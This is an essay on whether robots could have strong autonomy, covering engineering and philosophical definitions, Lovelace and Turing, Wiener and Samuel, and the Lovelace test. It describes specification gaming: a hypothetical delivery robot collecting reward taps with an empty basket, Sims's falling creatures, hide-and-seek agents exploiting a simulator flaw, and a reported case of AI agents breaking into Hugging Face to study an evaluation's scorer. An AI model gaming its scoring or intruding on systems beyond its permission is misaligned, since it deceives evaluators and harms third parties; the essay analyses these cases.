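# Strong Autonomy in Robots: The Concept, Its Criteria, and Whether a Machine Could Meet Them

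## What strong autonomy means, and how it differs from an engineer's autonomy

Strong autonomy is the ability to act freely and intentionally on one's own goals, as people ordinarily suppose adult humans do. In discussions of robots, it is contrasted with weak autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human supervision, a task that someone else has set. Robots with weak autonomy already clean floors, drive cars and explore Mars. Philosophers, lawyers and roboticists disagree about whether any machine could have strong autonomy. The disagreement matters for blame because a machine that acted freely on its own goals, unlike a tool, might have to answer for the harm it caused. Here, a robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A program that acts only through computers is a software agent.

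Suppose a wheeled robot is delivering groceries to an address it received from a company's server. When it reaches a street closed for roadworks, its cameras detect the barrier, its software computes another route, and it completes the delivery. The robot governed itself in the sense that no human steered it around the obstacle. But it governed very little in another sense, because it did not choose to deliver groceries, would have taken the same detour if they had been stolen, and could not have come to think the errand pointless.

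### The engineer's sense

Engineers would call this robot autonomous, in a sense of the word that is older than computers. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Autonomy*, a web page on the vocabulary of robotics, traces this sense to the fly-ball governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. The governor was autonomous in that it controlled the engine without human intervention, but it had no "political autonomy", the website's term for the independence of someone who refuses to take orders. Robots have "computational autonomy", the capability to perform a task independently, which comes in levels of initiative. A robot may simply work unsupervised, may also have permission to change the constraints on how it does the task, or may have permission to change the task itself. The delivery robot on its detour has reached the middle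 level at most, and a human gave it that permission.

The roboticist Robin Murphy (2019) gives a fuller account of the engineering sense in *Automation and Autonomy*, the slides for a chapter of her textbook on AI robotics. She draws four contrasts between autonomy and automation, concerning plans, actions, models of the world, and how a machine represents what it knows.

An automated machine repeatedly executes a plan that someone worked out once, as a welding arm does in a car factory. An autonomous machine keeps generating new plans, as the delivery robot did at the barrier. Engineers can model the welding arm's actions deterministically, so that a given command in a given position always yields the same movement. A robot among pedestrians, dogs and rain is, in Murphy's words, "too complex to model deterministically", so she classes its actions as non-deterministic. The term describes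 the engineer's model and leaves open whether physical law fixes what the robot does. Even a robot whose program always gave the same output for the same input could be non-deterministic in this sense.

The models differ in whether they assume a closed or an open world. Under the closed-world assumption, the designers know everything relevant in advance and the model contains all of it. A factory can make this assumption true by controlling the workspace and presenting every part in the same position and orientation, and the robot arm may then need no external sensors. In an open world, the model is only partly right, and nobody knows beforehand which part is wrong. The delivery robot's map, for example, wrongly showed an open street. In representation, automated machines mostly work on signals, such as a distance reading that a control loop keeps within limits, while autonomous ones work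 on symbols, such as the labels "barrier" and "pavement". Murphy treats autonomy and automation as a blend of these four aspects and expects designers to draw on both. The delivery robot's wheel motors presumably run on signals, while its route planner handles symbols.

None of the four contrasts addresses where the goal comes from. Murphy uses a standard AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent as a system that perceives its environment and takes actions which maximize its chances of success. Success here means achieving a specific goal or mission. She adds that a robot may replan to cope with a surprise but cannot go beyond its programming. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig makes the same observation in *Fully autonomous AI* (2019), and finds this notion of autonomy "oddly weak". He says engineers assume that the agent has a fixed goal or "utility function", a rule for scoring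 outcomes. The designers have settled in general terms what the machine is to do, and "autonomous" describes only whether it can carry out that general instruction in concrete situations.

### Personal autonomy and Kant's autonomy

An engineer's autonomy is weak compared with two older senses of the word, both of which apply primarily to persons. Personal autonomy is living by one's own values. A woman exercises it if she leaves a law firm to keep bees because, on reflection, that is the life she cares about, but not if she does so under hypnosis. According to Michael Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on autonomous AI, a fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own life-plan and modify it in the light of experience and evidence. In doing so, it is guided by its "pro-attitudes", which are roughly the higher-order desires, values and beliefs that record what it approves of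 or prefers. Because everyone's values come from somewhere, it is hard to say what makes them a person's own. *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) notes that philosophers have produced a wide range of competing accounts of the special relation autonomous agents have to their desires and values.

Immanuel Kant meant something stricter by autonomy. The word comes from the Greek *auto*, "by oneself", and *nomos*, "law", and for Kant an autonomous will gives itself the law. It acts on a principle that its own reason recognises as binding on every rational being, rather than following appetite, custom or command. That principle is the moral law, so autonomy in Kant's sense is inseparable from morality, whereas personal autonomy is not. A swindler who has thought hard about what he values and lives accordingly may well have personal autonomy, but his swindles are not autonomous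 acts in Kant's sense.

The engineering sense describes how a machine works, while calling a person autonomous in either philosophical sense usually also implies something about how others ought to treat that person. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, warn against sliding from the descriptive use to the normative one, from "nobody steers this robot" to "this robot is free". They rank tools in six forms, from the hand axe up to a totally autonomous entity, which they regard as conceivable but still science fiction. Just below that entity are robots that set some of their own aims under human monitoring. Their example is a social robot that records in its user's profile that he keeps forgetting his door key and, without instructions, starts playing memory games with him.

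Nobody programmed that aim into the social robot, and it does seem to go a step beyond the grocery robot. But the games are a means to helping the user, which is a goal the makers chose. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to another. Totschnig reserves "full autonomy" for an agent that can decide on its own final goal. The social robot doesn't meet that standard, because it has only found a new way to pursue the goal its makers gave it.

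### Bertolini's two conditions

In *Robots as Products* (2013), the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini distinguishes strong from weak autonomy to work out whether calling robots "autonomous" gives anyone grounds to change the rules on liability. He found that social scientists used the word in three ways. Some meant self-awareness, which leads to free will and makes whoever has it a moral agent. Others meant the ability to interact intelligently with an operating environment, and others the ability to learn. Bertolini calls self-aware free will "strong autonomy" and intelligent interaction "weak autonomy", a distinction he takes from "Action and Autonomy", a 2012 chapter by Mathias Gutman, Benjamin Rathgeber and Tareq Syed.

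His strong sense depends on what a moral agent is. In Murphy's usage, an agent need only perceive and act towards success. Philosophers generally ask for intentional agency, which Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines as the capacity to act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A moral agent is an agent that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. An agent need not be a moral agent, and *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* ties this distinction to accountability. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) uses three grades of agency: basic, autonomous and moral.

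A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Every moral agent is usually assumed to be a moral patient too, but some patients are not agents. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices. On the standard view, adult humans are moral agents, while animals, robots and groups of people are not. Hakli and Mäkelä report this view in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* but do not start from it. They think it is worth testing robots against the conditions for responsibility whether or not humans meet those conditions.

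Bertolini takes two conditions for a moral agent's actions from Tomis Kapitan's dictionary entry on the free will problem. The actions must be undetermined, and therefore free, and they must pursue an end that is properly the agent's own. When an outcome merely follows from given conditions, he sees a process, or a behaviour in the case of an animal, which an observer can describe only *as if* it served a purpose, whereas an action really is a means to an end.

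The requirement that actions not be determined raises the question of whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the state of a system and the laws governing it fix everything it does next. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this, and those who also believe that people have free will are called libertarians. Bertolini's wording in effect takes the incompatibilist side, but he does not argue for it. His requirement rules out any deterministic machine, whatever its goals, and it rules out human beings too if their brains are deterministic. List also holds that a free agent must have alternatives to choose from, but he understands "alternatives" in a way that determinism allows. On his view, one can keep Bertolini's requirement about ends and drop the one about determination.

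The requirement about ends separates the delivery robot from a human courier. If a barrier blocks the way, both can find a detour to a destination that someone else picked. Bertolini points out that the law is familiar with this kind of arrangement, in which a legal agent acts for a principal, towards an end the principal has set, with some freedom over how to get there. But the courier took the job for reasons of her own, perhaps to pay her rent, and she can quit, whereas the robot makes the delivery only because its makers and owners want it to. Gutman, Rathgeber and Syed call the machine's condition "heteronomous autonomy", meaning latitude in how to do a thing under a rule that comes from somebody else. Bertolini allows that a machine could have this to the highest degree, up to awareness of its environment, and remain weakly autonomous. In his judgement, no robot of 2013 met his two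 conditions, and he also reports an argument that no artefact ever could.

He treats learning as a separate matter. Suppose the delivery robot finds the market square impassable on three consecutive Saturdays and then avoids it on that day. It has learned, by a common definition, because its performance has improved through experience, but its goal is still the one the company set. Learning also doesn't make a machine more autonomous by making it harder to predict. As Bertolini notes, autonomy and unpredictability do not always go together. A machine that works alone may do what everyone expects, and one under a human operator's constant control may do something nobody foresaw.

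Other writers give learning a more central role. Bächle (2023) reports in *The age of machine autonomy* that engineers distinguish automatic systems, which react to a threshold as a thermostat does, from automated systems, which follow detailed preset rules, and autonomous systems, which can abstract patterns for themselves. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose analysis Wheeler discusses, treats autonomy as a matter of degree and learning as one of its three dimensions. On her account, a system is more autonomous the more its past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more those mechanisms emerge from within rather than from outside design, and the more the system can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler finds that even all three dimensions together do not secure what he requires of a fully autonomous agent, a life-plan that it arrived at itself. Bertolini,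 unlike Boden, does not count learning towards autonomy at all, but neither he nor Wheeler would accept it as enough for strong autonomy.

### Three marks

People who suspect that a robot has gone beyond weak autonomy tend to cite one of three signs: it exceeds its designers' intentions, it acts non-deterministically, or it makes ethical choices. The first comes from debates about machines that learn or evolve, the second from debates about free will, and the third from machine ethics, the study of how machines might behave well. Each sign can occur without the other two.

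Evolutionary robotics offers a case of exceeded intentions alone. Engineers generate a population of random controllers, score the robot's performance under each, copy and vary the best, and repeat until one of them passes a test that the engineers have set. The purpose, as Bertolini describes it, is to find solutions that nobody had conceived. Suppose that the winning controller takes a walking robot across a room in a sideways lurch that astonishes the laboratory. Once the search is over, that controller can be a fixed program which gives the same output for the same input every time, and there is nothing ethical about crossing a room. (Even the sense in which the lurch exceeds anyone's intentions is a limited one. The engineers wanted a robot that could cross the room, and they have one.)

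A robot vacuum cleaner would have non-determinism alone if a chip that measures quantum noise were used to set the angle at which it turns away from each wall. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines that angle in advance. But the designers intended the turns to be random, because random turns cover a floor reasonably well, and the turns involve no ethical choice.

It is harder to find an example of ethical choice without the other two. Imagine a rescue robot in a burning building that estimates how many people are in each of two rooms and enters the one where it expects to save more, following a fixed rule that its designers wrote for such situations. The philosopher James Moor, whose classification the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, would call a machine that estimates utility by formal methods an explicit ethical agent, a grade below a full ethical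 agent such as an average adult. In that modest sense the robot makes an ethical choice, and the choice is both intended and determined. A libertarian will object that a determined choice is not a choice. If that is right, nothing can choose ethically without also acting non-deterministically, so this example persuades only compatibilists and people who are content with the modest sense.

An engineer could combine all this in one machine, such as a rescue robot with an evolved gait, a rule for saving the most people, and a quantum chip to break ties between equally crowded rooms. The robot would have all three marks, at least in their modest senses, but hardly anyone would conclude that it had goals of its own. The marks are not obviously necessary for strong autonomy either. If compatibilism is true, a strongly autonomous being could be fully deterministic. And if a designer intentionally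 built a being that chooses its own ends, the being would be doing what its designer intended when it chose them. It therefore seems better to treat the marks as evidence of strong autonomy, some of it weaker than the rest, than as a definition.

### One term, several meanings

Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, uses "strong autonomy" differently from Bertolini, to mean the ability to set one's own goals and values and to act on them. Weak autonomy, for Yamada, is the ability to choose the means to goals that come from outside. In his design, a machine that can only perceive, remember, describe states of affairs and move is reactive. Adding a function that weighs perceptions and memories and selects actions makes it weakly autonomous. It becomes strongly autonomous with a further function that can restructure all the others, including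 the standards by which it evaluates actions, which allows it to change its goals. The design does not require consciousness or intention, and nothing in it depends on indeterminism. Yamada would therefore count a robot that revised its own values by an unconscious and wholly deterministic process as strongly autonomous, while Bertolini would count it as weakly autonomous at best.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of how humans and AI systems share authority, departs more radically by disregarding the origin of a goal. It defines an agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, and "delegated" if somebody does. A driverless car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is delegated, however well it drives without help, and so is the delivery robot. But if the delivery company went bankrupt, nobody took over its servers,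 and the robot kept travelling around town on its last standing orders, it would seem to have become autonomous by this definition without any change in the machine.

| Work | Its term | What an agent needs in order to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Bertolini | strong autonomy | undetermined action towards an end of its own, with self-consciousness |
| Yamada | strong autonomy | the ability to set and revise its own goals and values |
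| Totschnig | full autonomy | the ability to decide on its own final goal |
| Wheeler | full autonomy | a life-plan that it arrived at itself and can modify |
| Funk and Coeckelbergh | autonomy, the sixth form of tool | all the sensory and cognitive capacities of a human body |
| *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* | autonomous agency | no one else with authority over its pursuit of its goals |

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study of how people assign causes when AI is involved, treats autonomy as continuous and many-sided. It includes both freedom from outside control and the self-generation of goals under self-directedness, rather than choosing between them. The two need separate treatment, because the bankrupt company's robot is free from outside control but has generated no goals. Conversely, a person in prison has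 lost much of her freedom from outside control but keeps her own goals, and nobody doubts that she is a moral agent. Whether a robot could be a moral agent depends on whether it can act freely and whether its goals are its own, and depends little on the authority that others hold over it.

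## Going beyond what the designers intended

A robot can go beyond its designers' intentions in four ways that are easy to confuse. It can produce an output nobody foresaw, reach an intended goal by unintended means, pursue an unintended goal, or adopt a goal for itself. The grocery robot could in principle do all four once the company gives it software that learns from experience.

Suppose a robot stops beside a shop window for twenty minutes because its engineers wrote a rule that it should let oncoming robots pass, and it mistakes its own reflection for another robot. The engineers didn't foresee this behavior because they hadn't worked out everything that followed from their rule, but the rule accounts for it completely.

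A month later the robot crosses the busiest junction on its route in half the usual time. It has learned by trial and error to follow closely behind pushchairs, because drivers stop for them. It still delivers the groceries, as the company wanted, but it uses a method the company didn't intend and would probably have forbidden if anyone there had thought of it.

Next, the company changes the training so that the robot earns a reward whenever a customer taps "received" on a phone. Customers tap the button to stop the robot beeping at the door, whether or not it has brought anything, and the robot soon starts making its rounds with an empty basket. It now pursues taps instead of deliveries. The company did not intend this end, although its own scoring rule produced it.

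Finally, suppose the robot comes to regard collecting taps as pointless. Its training doesn't reward helping tourists, but it judges that they need help, starts guiding lost ones to the station, and continues when the company reduces its reward. If that description were literally true, the robot would have an adopted end.

Only the adopted end meets Bertolini's requirement that a strongly autonomous agent pursue an end of its own. Whether an output is unforeseen depends on the observer, and it would be odd if a machine's autonomy did too. *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) describes how Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, entertained audiences with a machine that counted 1, 2, 3 and so on, then changed its behaviour after a certain number of steps. His guests could not have foreseen the change, but Babbage had arranged it with a pair of linked gear wheels.

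Finding a better way across a junction takes some competence, but competence about means already belongs to weak autonomy. An unintended end looks more like strong autonomy, because the robot's goal has come apart from the company's. Yet a goal can fail to be the company's without being the robot's own. If a printer's error turns a teaspoon of salt into a tablespoon, the cake is not what the author of the recipe intended, and nobody would credit the recipe with a taste for salt. (Whether a goal that designers installed, deliberately or by accident, could later become the robot's own depends on what makes any goal one's own.)

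### Lovelace's claim and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace made the classic case that machines do not go beyond what people tell them to do. She wrote that Babbage's Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer he designed but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing (1950) quoted her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The paper also proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation.

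Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to think that a machine could think for itself, but a lack of evidence does not prove that none could. He also argued that if some discrete-state machine, one that moves in steps between distinct states, can think for itself or originate things, then in a sense the Analytical Engine could too. The Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic that machine. The argument leaves open whether any machine does originate anything.

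He also considered two variants of her claim. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own "original work" was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he calculated too hastily what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the surprise was a creative act of his own mind and no credit to the machine, but he argued that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a machine, a book or a man. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that whoever grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

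Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), called Turing's reply about surprise "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy passage quoted by Mind Matters (2020). They grant that computers do things we don't intend, because we are not clever or careful enough, or because the hardware occasionally fails. But they argue that we shouldn't want to say the computer has originated something in any of these cases. They seem right about cases like the robot at the shop window, where the surprise came only from what the engineers had failed to work out.

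Turing's remark about teaching is harder to dismiss. If a work is original only when nothing in it derives from teachers or general principles, then humans aren't original either. Some programs of the 1950s were original in the weaker sense of producing something new and worthwhile from what they were taught. The Logic Theory Program, written by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw in 1956, proved theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that at least one of its proofs was shorter and more "elegant" than Russell and Whitehead's. Newell, Simon and Shaw had wanted proofs of such theorems, so even this was a new way of doing what they intended.

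Turing put his hopes in learning. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, in which a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a few minds, a single idea sets off a whole theory, and he asked whether anyone could make a machine "supercritical" in this way. He planned to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it, partly with rewards and punishments that would make it more or less likely to repeat its last action. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

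Turing also saw how a teacher might cheat. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes his remark that someone could easily arrange a machine's experiences so that they built it up into "a previously intended form". He thought this almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. So for Turing, a learning machine had to go beyond what its teachers intended for the test to be fair. A machine could meet this condition for being credited with intelligence even if all its goals came from its teachers.

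### Wiener and Samuel

By 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM had programmed a computer to play checkers (draughts) and to improve with practice. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and a redundant and incomplete list of features that people thought were relevant to the game. He did not specify how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it counted for or against a player. One routine stored past positions and their outcomes, and another adjusted how the program evaluated positions. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that after 8 or 10 hours of playing time, the program could play better than the person who wrote it. That was a modest standard. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes a respectable program that could easily defeat novices, and notes that Samuel's work gave the false impression that checkers was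 a solved game.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, drew a larger conclusion from programs like this. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He thought a checkers machine that learns showed originality in its tactics and even in the detailed weighting of its strategy, though its list of factors to consider might be rigid. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but this understanding might arrive long after the machine had finished its task, too late to prevent a disaster.

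Yet the disasters in Wiener's examples come from machines, or magical servants, that stick to the purpose someone gave them. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learned from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted. The war machine resembles the robot with the empty basket, since both pursue a score that differs from what people cared about, and neither has adopted an end of its own.

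Samuel replied in *Science* that September that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that it has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. The intentions it seems to show are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who disagrees, according to Samuel, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

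Samuel's view is largely compatible with Wiener's. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" leave room for tactics that nobody foresaw, and Wiener's machines get their main purpose from people. But Samuel treated what a programmer specifies as if it were what the programmer intends. In the case of the empty basket, the engineers specified a reward for taps, and the robot's beeping follows from that reward by rules they wrote. Samuel's description fits this case, but nobody intended the robot to collect taps. Wiener warned about this gap between specification and intention when he said that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire.

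Samuel's argument against machines adopting their own ends relied on a choice between believing in magic and viewing human beings as mechanical, and some of his contemporaries readily accepted the mechanical view. According to Burck, Newell and Simon argued that a man is no more or less determinate than a computer, because his genes program him at birth and the rest depends on how he absorbs what life gives him. If they are right and people still have goals of their own, then being mechanical does not by itself prevent a machine from having them.

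Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them. He put the chance at about that of every American having a coronary on the same night. He was no more worried two decades later, when he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981). He was commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener himself had denied that machines threatened us with an independent will. The robot with the empty basket illustrates the danger Wiener saw instead, "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

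### What "programmed" means when a machine learns

Murphy's claim that a robot cannot go beyond its programming is a present-day version of Samuel's. She connects it with bounded rationality, the idea that every cognitive agent has limits. Unlike Samuel, she separates the program from the intention. She describes functional failure, in which a robot does what it was programmed to do but not what its programmers intended, as one of the main ways intelligent robots fail. So Murphy can accept that a robot exceeds its designers' intentions while denying that it exceeds its program. How much this denial rules out depends on what counts as programming.

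If programming a behaviour means writing it out, the claim is false of machines that learn. Nobody wrote the weights that Samuel's program used to beat him. An essay in The American Scholar defends Lovelace by describing the computer as a device that "preserves our thoughts in executable form". That description fits a payroll program, but it is hard to say whose thought the trick with the pushchairs was. The claim is doubtful even for some programs that don't learn. Wheeler describes Craig Reynolds's simulation of flocking, in which each virtual bird follows three rules. Roughly, it must not get too close to the birds around it, must not get too far from them, and must keep to about their speed. The birds formed flocks that held together while getting past obstacles, although none of the rules mentions a flock.

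If whatever results from running a program instead counts as programmed, Murphy's claim is true of every computer. But it would also be true of a robot that ran on software and had adopted its own ends, so it cannot show that no robot could adopt its own ends. A passage in Creative Computing (1977) uses this point, accepting that a computer that thinks, learns and creates will do so because of its program. But according to the passage, the program would analyse its own performance, diagnose its failures and change itself accordingly, and such a machine could be more intelligent than its programmer, who could not accurately predict what it would do.

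A more informative reading is that programming fixes the range of things a machine could come to do. Samuel's program could change the weights on its list of features, but no amount of practice would have led it to play chess. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that keep learning in the world, distinguishes designs that determine the content of a system's behaviour from designs that determine only its form. Prescriptive rules specify what the system will do, while sufficiently general heuristics leave open which goals it will set itself and which skills it will acquire. Murphy's claim is true of both kinds of design, but it is much more informative about a welding arm than about a robot with general learning methods, whose range nobody may be able to describe in advance.

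### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a test that takes Lovelace's demand for origination seriously. They thought the Turing test encouraged programmers to trick people into believing that shallow symbol manipulation was a mind. Their alternative concerns what the designer of a machine knows about how it produced its output. Combining the wording in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) with that in *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), an artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes if and only if:

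1. A produces an output o.
2. o results from processes that A could repeat.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge-base and core functions.

The output might be a story, a melody or a proof. It must be repeatable, which excludes lucky accidents such as a hardware fault that happens to print a good line of verse. Most machines fail the requirement that their designers be unable to explain the output. A designer's laziness or forgetfulness doesn't help a machine pass, because someone else with the same knowledge and resources must also be unable to explain it. The robot at the shop window fails because its engineers can explain what it did by citing the rule about oncoming robots.

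Systems that learn might seem to pass the test too easily. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) suggests that generative models, which learn from examples to produce new text or images, come closer to passing because no expert is behind what they produce. It therefore also requires the system to tell itself apart from others, above all from its creator, and to claim the product as its own. A machine could easily print "I made this" under every picture, so the added requirement is only as useful as our means of finding out whether a machine has an idea of itself.

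The word "explain" is also ambiguous. Suppose the grocery robot steers by means of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights learned in training. In one sense, its engineers can explain the trick with the pushchairs, because training rewarded fast crossings and following pushchairs made crossings faster. If that explanation is enough, hardly any trained system will pass the test. But the engineers may not know which weights respond to a pushchair or how they combine to steer the wheels. If the test requires an explanation at that level, the robot passes, but it also passes when it stops at a red light, which nobody would call creative.

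On this stricter reading, a robot could pass one year and fail the next without changing, because researchers had found better ways to analyse its network. Bringsjord and colleagues' complaint about surprise then applies to their own test, since a failure to explain may also show only that we are not clever enough. They could reply that even someone who understood the design perfectly could not explain a real pass. But it is then hard to see how an ordinary digital computer could pass, as Lovelace might have agreed, because each step of its computation follows from its program and data.

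The computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that the original test lacks clear or measurable parameters, as R&D World reports. In his Lovelace 2.0 test of 2014, a human judge asks for a particular type of creative work that meets constraints stated in ordinary language. The machine's score is the average number of challenges it passes per judge. This version is much easier to measure, but it no longer tests whether a machine goes beyond what people intend, because the machine passes by producing what a person asked for. Neither version tests whether a machine has adopted an end, since it could write inexplicable stories whenever people ordered them without caring about anything on its own account.

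### Simulated creatures, curious robots and the Hugging Face break-in

The best-known early cases of machines exceeding their designers' intentions come from simulations. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, hoping for ones that moved in interesting ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) recounts that when creatures were scored on their average speed over the ground, the process produced tall, rigid ones that fell over, which gave them a high speed on the way down. Sims wanted locomotion but had specified speed, so evolution favoured an end that was unintended in the same sense as the taps. The creatures had no idea of speed or of anything else, which shows that a machine can depart from its designer's wishes without having a goal of its own.

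Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of software agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when none of them was in view, and the seekers when at least one was. The researchers did not reward either team for using the objects. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. The seekers then learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator that let an agent standing on a box grip it and still propel itself. They rode boxes across the arena to look over the walls. The researchers had neither expected nor intended this method, but the seekers were using it to find the hiders, as they had been trained to do.

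Some recent robots seem to come closer to adopting an end, because they generate goals as well as methods. Van Lier and colleagues describe open-ended learning, in which designers give a robot the general task of learning as much as possible. The robot generates its own signals of novelty, surprise or improving competence, which drive it to discover new goals and practise them. A robot arm might nudge a drawer by chance, detect that something new had happened, and practise opening the drawer until it stopped improving. Van Lier and colleagues note that such methods can give robots skills that nobody anticipated when designing them, which is useful when requests are vague or the surroundings keep changing. They also regard the fully open-ended form as remote from applied robotics, where people mostly build machines for a specific purpose.

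The designers did not specifically choose opening the drawer, but like the social robot's memory games, it serves a goal that designers did choose, in this case learning. Van Lier and colleagues set aside the choice of final goals, which they call a characteristic of "human or full autonomy". Self-generated goals of this sort are therefore best understood as means that the designers did not intend, even though the robot represents each one as a goal.

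The most serious recent case involves software agents. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this primarily to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

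If the agents were trying to understand the scorer in order to score well, the break-in was an unintended means. Whether the end was intended depends on how one describes it. The evaluators wanted the agents to do well by solving the problems, and had no more use for a high score obtained in some other way than the delivery company had for taps without groceries. On that description, the agents were pursuing an unintended end as well. (Who should answer for the harm is a separate problem, and the agents' exceeding everyone's intentions does not settle it.)

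METR's finding is little evidence that the agents had adopted an end for themselves. Their interest in the scorer derives from a test that people had set, much as a pupil who breaks into the staff room to read the marking scheme still cares about the exam. The agents could conceivably have become interested in the scorer for its own sake. If they kept investigating it when nothing they learned could affect their score, that would be evidence of such an interest, but even then their training might simply have given them another end that nobody intended.

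## Non-deterministic behaviour and free choice

People call a robot's behaviour non-deterministic for at least four reasons, and only one of them is that nothing settled in advance what it would do. If the grocery robot takes different streets to the same address on two mornings, that does not by itself show that it could have gone either way and made a choice, as a neighbour might conclude.

### Four things people call non-determinism

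Physical indeterminism is the kind that matters most in debates about free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) explains that if some laws of nature are probabilistic, determinism is false and an event can have a real chance of less than 1, whatever anyone knows about it. Quantum laws may be probabilistic, though this remains controversial. If they are, and the robot contains a quantum noise chip like the vacuum cleaner's, nothing in the world's past determines the chip's next reading.

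Most programs get their random numbers more easily, from a formula. The formula starts with a number called the seed and generates a sequence from it. The same seed always gives the same sequence, but an onlooker can't normally tell these pseudo-random numbers from truly random ones. Turing noted that a computer could get much the same effect from the digits of pi as from throwing a die. He added that people sometimes said a computer with a random element had free will, though he would not use the phrase himself.

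A wholly deterministic robot can also behave differently on two mornings because conditions around it have changed. Turing observed that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He thought digital computers were free of this sensitivity because they jump between clearly separate states, so a slight disturbance in a circuit does not turn a 1 into a 0. But the robot's computer gets its data from the street, where a passing cloud can darken the camera image slightly, causing the software to miss a pedestrian and the robot to turn left instead of right.

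Finally, people call behaviour non-deterministic when they can't predict it. Murphy's engineering sense is close to this, since she applies the word to systems too complex to model deterministically. The robot's route might baffle a customer, seem fairly regular to an engineer who has read the logs, and still follow strictly from physical law. Determinism does not imply that anyone could know the laws, let alone use them to predict everything.

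### A robot with three routes

Suppose the robot's planner gives the canal path a score of 2, the high street 1 and the hill 0. The engineers want the robot to keep gathering data about all three routes, so instead of always taking the canal path, it picks at random, favouring higher scores. A common rule makes the probability of each route proportional to exp(score/T), where exp is the exponential function and the engineers set T, the "temperature". At T = 1 the weights are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the canal path has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. Halving T doubles every exponent, so the robot favours the best route more heavily.

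| Route | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| High street | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Hill | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

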